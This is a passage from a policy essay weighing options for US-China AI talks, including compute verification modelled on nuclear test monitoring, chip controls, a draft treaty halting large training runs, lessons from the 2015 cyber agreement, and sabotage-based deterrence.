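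Having a measurable task is the condition that carries over best to computing. Two governments could imitate the Joint Verification Experiment. Each would train a model of an agreed size while the other's team estimated the number of operations from power use and network traffic. A run of 10²⁴ operations would be large enough for a trial and would occupy about 1,300 B200 chips for nine days. Combining several independent methods would make the estimate more precise, as it does with different kinds of seismic wave.

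The Nevada formula gave estimates that were too high for Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, and a formula based on Nvidia chips could likewise give inaccurate estimates for the same work on Huawei chips. The two teams would also need to avoid this mistake. Trial runs of known size on both kinds of chip would reveal the difference before either side accused the other of cheating.

Dangerous abilities are harder to measure this way because they have no unit comparable to the kiloton. Specialists could still practise on open-weight models, as seismologists practised on earthquakes. Unlike the size of an earthquake, though, a model's score depends on how skilfully the testers question it.

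Technical work on AI would be harder to protect from other disputes than seismology was. Before 1958 seismology was a small academic field with little commercial value, while AI is central to the disputes over chips and distillation. The current dialogue also runs through trade negotiations, and a large arms sale to Taiwan could stop it even if trade went well. A group with many member countries and a chair from neither power would be more durable, though it would probably move more slowly. National teams could keep working between its meetings.

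Speed matters more for AI than it did for seismology. The Group of Scientific Experts could spend twenty years on its design because the physics of an explosion stayed the same while the instruments improved. If better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, as assumed earlier, the computing needed for a given ability would more than halve in nine months, the time between the Washington summit and the second joint test, so an agreed threshold would be out of date before the specialists had finished testing how to measure it.

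A group on AI would therefore do better to start with tasks that are slow to become outdated, such as confirming how many chips a site contains, or with tasks it can finish within a year. It should also expect its early findings to be wrong. In 1959 the scientists spent weeks arguing about whether the previous year's report was binding, as the Soviet delegation held, or a first estimate, as the Americans did. AI specialists could avoid that argument by agreeing at the start to repeat their tests every few months and replace any result that no longer holds.

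## Other approaches: negotiated limits, leader-led bargains and refusing talks

Seismologists had almost twenty years to develop their network before governments were ready to negotiate a complete nuclear test ban. Critics of technical working groups doubt that there is that much time with AI, or expect Beijing to use the time to catch up. Most would still let specialists meet, but they disagree with supporters about what else the United States and China should do, and in what order.

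### Limits after a period of pressure

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia before he led American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that the two countries will eventually need agreements that limit both, because terrorists who used AI to make a biological weapon could threaten either. But he thinks Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he estimated that China was about eight months behind. If Beijing expects to close that gap, it is unlikely to accept a limit that would prevent it from catching up.

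He would therefore tighten chip controls, which he thinks could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months, while keeping a narrow safety dialogue open. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so its developers depend heavily on chips they buy, rent or smuggle. Once Beijing saw American AI as a grave threat, it would value even modest limits on that technology. It would also be more afraid to cheat, because better American models would help Washington detect violations and retaliate.

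The running example shows why this might work. If a limit would freeze China in second place, mutual restraint is worth only 2.5 to Beijing, compared with 3 for racing alone and 2 for mutual racing. Even if Beijing fully trusted Washington, it would keep the agreement only if inspectors had at least a 1/2 chance of catching it cheating in time. If American pressure cut the value of mutual racing to 0.5 for Beijing, inspectors would need only a 1/5 chance.

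But a bigger lead also makes racing more attractive to Washington, and a president with a two-year lead might see no point in signing an agreement. Suppose mutual racing is now worth 3.5 to the United States instead of 2, while racing alone is still worth 5 and mutual restraint 4. Inspectors would then need a 2/3 chance of catching an American violation, up from 1/3, to give Washington a reason to comply.

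The gap on benchmark scores also narrowed during 2026, while McGuire's plan requires it to widen. He could fairly reply that Washington had not yet closed the loopholes he complained about, and that the November rule on remote computing is the first real test. But China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that Biden's export controls only strengthened Beijing's belief that it must not rely on another power for critical technology. If so, pressure works for a limited time. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the controls, cites analysts who expect a shortage of computing power to stop holding back Chinese AI within 24 to 36 months (Harding, 2026, *Xi Comes to Washington*).

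MacCarthy and Schonander also worry that the plan could harm the talks. They argue that Washington shouldn't use safety discussions to limit what Chinese models can do, though they don't object to using export controls for that purpose. Chinese officials who believed the dialogue was part of a pressure campaign would have little reason to send their best testers.

### A treaty to halt development

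The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants a much stricter limit soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and try to extend to every country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training new models of a size that was already common, though people could keep using existing models.

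Owners would have to put any group of more than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 of these chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. An unmonitored owner could therefore cheat only slowly, as long as algorithms stayed the same.

At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, however, a developer could match a forbidden run with a hundredth of the computing after a little over four years, and would no longer need approval. A single discovery can bring faster gains. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Their treaty would therefore also ban research aimed at more capable general models. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough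 for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

By the same arithmetic, slow diplomacy looks dangerous. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms was negotiated intermittently over nine years, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Nine years of threefold annual gains would reduce a run of 10²⁴ operations to about 5×10¹⁹, which a single B200 chip could complete in 14 hours. Scher and colleagues add that more chips will spread around the world in the meantime, and that governments may build secret data centres once they understand the stakes.

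But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign, so their plan begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds restrictions as political support grows. Sheehan's parallel safety work could fill those early stages. Sheehan would be content to stop there, but Scher and colleagues think doing so could be fatal.

They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade governments to halt. Whether it would persuade them depends on how leaders value extinction. If they see it as no worse than losing the race, which scores 0 in the running example, a 10% risk only lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 4.5, still above the 4 for mutual restraint. If they score extinction at −10, the value of racing alone falls to 3.5 and restraint is better, provided the other side restrains itself too.

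Abecassis points to former enemies that formed defensive coalitions against an urgent shared threat. Britain and the Soviet Union did this in the Second World War, when the German threat was obvious to both Churchill and Stalin. By contrast, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good". A leader who believes that won't give up an American lead to prevent a catastrophe he considers remote, even under a well-drafted treaty. Joint work by specialists might change such a belief, though probably not quickly.

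Some less drastic proposals would slow development rather than stop it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use the September dialogue to explore a slowdown. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese progress, and use the threat to secure a pace of development that binds both countries. Unlike an open-ended campaign to widen the US lead, this would give Beijing a way to end the pressure.

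### What happened after the 2015 cyber agreement

The main argument for starting with leaders is that only they can make a reluctant ministry cooperate. The September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi on commercial hacking is a good test of this. China had suspended the two countries' cyber working group more than a year earlier. In the summer of 2015, just before Xi's visit to Washington, the press reported that Obama was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and officials who had profited from stolen secrets. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

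On 25 September the presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. Burke (2021) observes in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that this was the first time a Chinese leader had accepted the American distinction between hacking for profit and hacking for national security. Two months later the G20 adopted nearly the same wording. The leaders also agreed to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*. The commitment came before the working groups, whereas supporters of working groups on AI propose starting with the groups.

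| Date | What observers reported |
| --- | --- |
| February 2013 | About 60 intrusions by the China-based groups that the security firm FireEye tracked |
| Mid-2014 | A steady decline begins |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce their agreement |
| September 2015 to June 2016 | 13 of the groups still break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 10 intrusions |
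| Late 2017 to 2018 | American officials see theft rising again |

The theft FireEye detected fell by more than 80%, but the agreement can't have caused most of the fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups and found that the decline began more than a year before the summit. It began around the time American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, while Xi was bringing military hackers under tighter central control and punishing officers who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because the groups wanted to avoid embarrassing him.

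Some of the theft may have moved or become harder to see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a report by the security firm Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies nearly tripled in early 2016. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned all along to shift the work from noisy military units to more skilful civilian spies.

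The improvement lasted two to three years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA said that Chinese behaviour had worsened over the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. He said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that attacks had fallen dramatically since the two presidents made it (Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*).

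Even then, others weren't sure China had broken the agreement. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*, from an Australian think tank, found little evidence of blatant violations, partly because the terms were ambiguous. Stealing the design of a navigation system, for example, could help an airline or an air force, and the presidents never said whether the agreement covered such a theft. The American government was also divided that summer. The US Trade Representative had accused China of a violation, while the State Department would say only that it was monitoring compliance (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

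Burke suggests that Xi may have seen the agreement as a personal promise to Obama that expired when Trump took office. Segal and Laskai consider another explanation, that Beijing saw little left to gain from compliance once Trump imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Under either explanation, an AI deal settled between Trump and Xi might not last. The 2015 wording would also do little to resolve the current dispute over distillation, because a Chinese developer could say it had bought a model's answers rather than stolen anything, and because almost every advanced model has both commercial and military uses.

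The summits of 2026 suggest that Beijing has also become more careful about how it carries out its side of a deal. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, says China was on track to meet its soybean pledge but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to fulfil promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher. That habit would suit a staged AI agreement, but someone in each government would have to define and check every stage. The Asia Society analysts doubt that either government has the institutions to do this.

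### Chips in exchange for safety

A bargain between leaders could go further and give Beijing what it has asked for most often. In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would relax export controls on advanced chips, and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Beijing would have more to lose by breaking its word than under an agreement to exchange test methods, which offers China little that it badly wants. Companies that had built their businesses on American chips would lobby hard to keep them coming.

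American analysts who agree on little else reject a grand bargain with China. Singer, who favours technical talks, calls it neither realistic nor desirable and says the United States should refuse such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for limits on Chinese open-weight models. McGuire thinks a deal would help China catch up and leave Washington hoping that China behaves well. Harding opposes any agreement that weakens existing controls.

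One reason for their objection is that China could abandon a safety rule overnight, while the United States could not recover chips it had shipped. A delivery of 100,000 B200s would let China perform nearly 8×10²⁶ operations every 90 days for years, whether or not it kept its promise. The United States would also be making concessions in return for measures that China may need for its own protection. If China already fears that terrorists will misuse its models, it has a reason to test them without U.S. concessions.

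Renting computing power to Chinese companies would avoid part of this problem. An American-controlled data centre in Malaysia could serve them while inspectors confirmed that China was complying with the agreement. If China stopped complying, the data centre could cut off the companies' access. The November chip rule requires licences for large arrangements of this kind, so Washington already has a way to grant access in stages.

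But the power to cut off China's access to AI, which would reassure Washington, would probably put Beijing off. Harding mentions a July report that a deal for Boeing aircraft was in trouble because China didn't want to depend on support that the United States could later restrict. Access to AI would create a far more serious dependence. To satisfy both governments, a deal would have to let Washington stop the supply only if China cheated. A neutral party might hold that power, though neither country has shown any sign of wanting one.

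### Rules for every country

China would rather work through the United Nations and its own World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Two governments can't deal with every danger alone. Anyone in the world can download an open-weight model, and Chinese companies train models on chips in Southeast Asia. A body with many members is also harder for one offended government to shut down, as the long life of the seismologists' group showed. Countries that had no part in writing a rule also have less reason to enforce it.

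Trump rejected this route in Shenzhen on 19 November, though reporters disagree about what he rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on the White House press pool, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle the technology. The Turkish state news agency's report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has him opposing "globalist" regulation. Only Anadolu's wording would leave him room to accept a strict agreement with China alone. Both accounts have him adding that AI has some bad elements that need careful management.

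Without the United States, a global body would leave out most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. It could still agree on definitions, train officials in poorer countries and set standards for the models its members use. American officials suspect that China wants the organisation mainly to gain influence. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI while it talked to Washington.

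The 2015 agreement between the US and China suggests starting with the two largest powers and bringing in other countries later. Burke doubts that the G20 would have condemned commercial hacking if the two had not agreed on the wording first. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep any global organisation separate from the bilateral talks for now, and would give it no regulatory powers. That would keep arguments over who leads the world out of the talks, but it would also give China less of what it says it wants.

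### Keeping the lead and saying little

Some Americans think the safest course is to stay ahead and expect very little from talks. They argue that if the most capable models are American, American companies will discover new dangers first, American agencies can prepare defences, and Beijing will be unable to threaten the United States with a capability Americans can't match. Dialogue could put that lead at risk by giving officials a reason to delay controls or by teaching Chinese visitors how American laboratories work. Harding doesn't oppose talking, but he would judge summits by what China does afterwards, and he doubts that guardrails would change its behaviour if nobody can verify or enforce them.

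ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that the critics fear Beijing will use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls, which is more or less what happened in Geneva in 2024. After the Shenzhen summit, Kuo Yu-jen, a scholar at a Taiwanese university, told Reuters that Xi had achieved his goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

However, dialogue did not stop Washington from tightening its chip rules in November. The Megaspeed affair is better evidence for the critics, if Trump was right that an official delayed restrictions to avoid a quarrel with China. Whether talks give Beijing time depends on how American officials behave.

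Both sides also learn from talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who says talks are "how we get visibility" into China's successes and failures. She adds that the United States needs to understand Chinese vulnerabilities before it can exploit them. This is a good answer to Americans who think only China learns from meetings, but it would do little to reassure Chinese officials invited to them.

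An American lead in AI may deter a Chinese attack, but it does nothing to prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory or to stop a criminal from doing harm with a downloaded Chinese model that is a few months behind the American frontier. The lead may also be too small to rely on. Sebastian Mallaby, a British writer who visited four Chinese cities in early 2026, judged the two countries to be level, according to a summary in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026). He concluded that Washington should work with Beijing on safety because it couldn't stop China's progress.

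### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance without trust or a signed agreement. They expect that if one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its own bid to fail. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

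In the harder version of the running example, a successful race is worth 5 and mutual restraint 4. If sabotage would leave the racing government with nothing, restraint is the better choice once the chance of sabotage exceeds one in five. A rival that could detect half of all secret projects and disable half of those it found would stop one in four, which is enough. Deterrence therefore seems to work with weaker detection than an agreement enforced only by a return to racing.

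False alarms would be much more dangerous, though. A mistaken accusation can wreck an agreement, but a mistaken strike on a data centre could start a war between two nuclear powers. It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. Even METR, with staff inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's rate of progress. A foreign intelligence agency would know far less and might have only days to decide. Faster progress would make a government more tempted to strike early. Developers could respond by hiding or dispersing their work, which would make it harder to detect.

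So deterrence still requires talks. Each government would have to know which projects the other would attack, and would need some way to explain that a project was harmless. Specialists could help with both, although they might find it hard to discuss safety tests with people whose colleagues were planning to sabotage their computers.

### Where the camps disagree

The treaty's supporters are in a hurry partly because they expect AI to take over most AI research soon. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for this run from 2028 to 2033. The Asia Society analysts expect technical talks to need at least one to two years, so a group that first met in early 2027 would finish in 2028 or early 2029. Leaders would then have several years to turn the results into commitments if the later forecasts are right, but they might have no time if the earlier ones are. METR's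 finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. But negotiations can be faster than START. In 2015, with sanctions looming, two governments that had stopped their cyber talks agreed on a text within weeks.

McGuire and Harding both doubt that Beijing would keep a promise. The cyber agreement partly supports them, because theft returned, but Beijing avoided visible violations for at least two years while relations with Washington gave it a reason to. China's record on farm purchases in 2026 is similarly mixed. Chinese officials can have the same doubt about the United States, which left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. For AI, this suggests that the two governments should expect a promise to last only as long as the side that made it has more to lose by breaking it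 than by keeping it.

The 2015 case also bears on whether pressure or reassurance is more likely to persuade Beijing. The threat of sanctions seems to have worked because Xi could avoid them by meeting a specific demand. The United States has never published conditions for lifting its chip controls, so Beijing responded by trying to make its own chips. Pressure without such conditions may slow China's developers, but it gives their government little reason to bargain. Reassurance has been tested even less, since neither government has made a concession on AI that required it to give up much.

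Some evidence suggests that Beijing takes the dangers more seriously than it did in 2024, whatever the reason. According to a Bloomberg column carried by Jewish World Review, the research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Publishing papers is much easier than accepting a limit, but this research makes the technical talks more likely to have competent people on both sides.

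The hardest question is whether such talks would lead to commitments or replace them. The seismologists' work helped once leaders wanted a treaty, and the cyber groups of 2015 came after the leaders had agreed. Neither case shows specialists persuading reluctant leaders. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri calls the incident channel a good start, but because it works only after something has gone wrong, he thinks the two countries should now discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. If officials took up that question in 2027 and set a date for answering it, the talks would be hard to dismiss as a way of passing the time.
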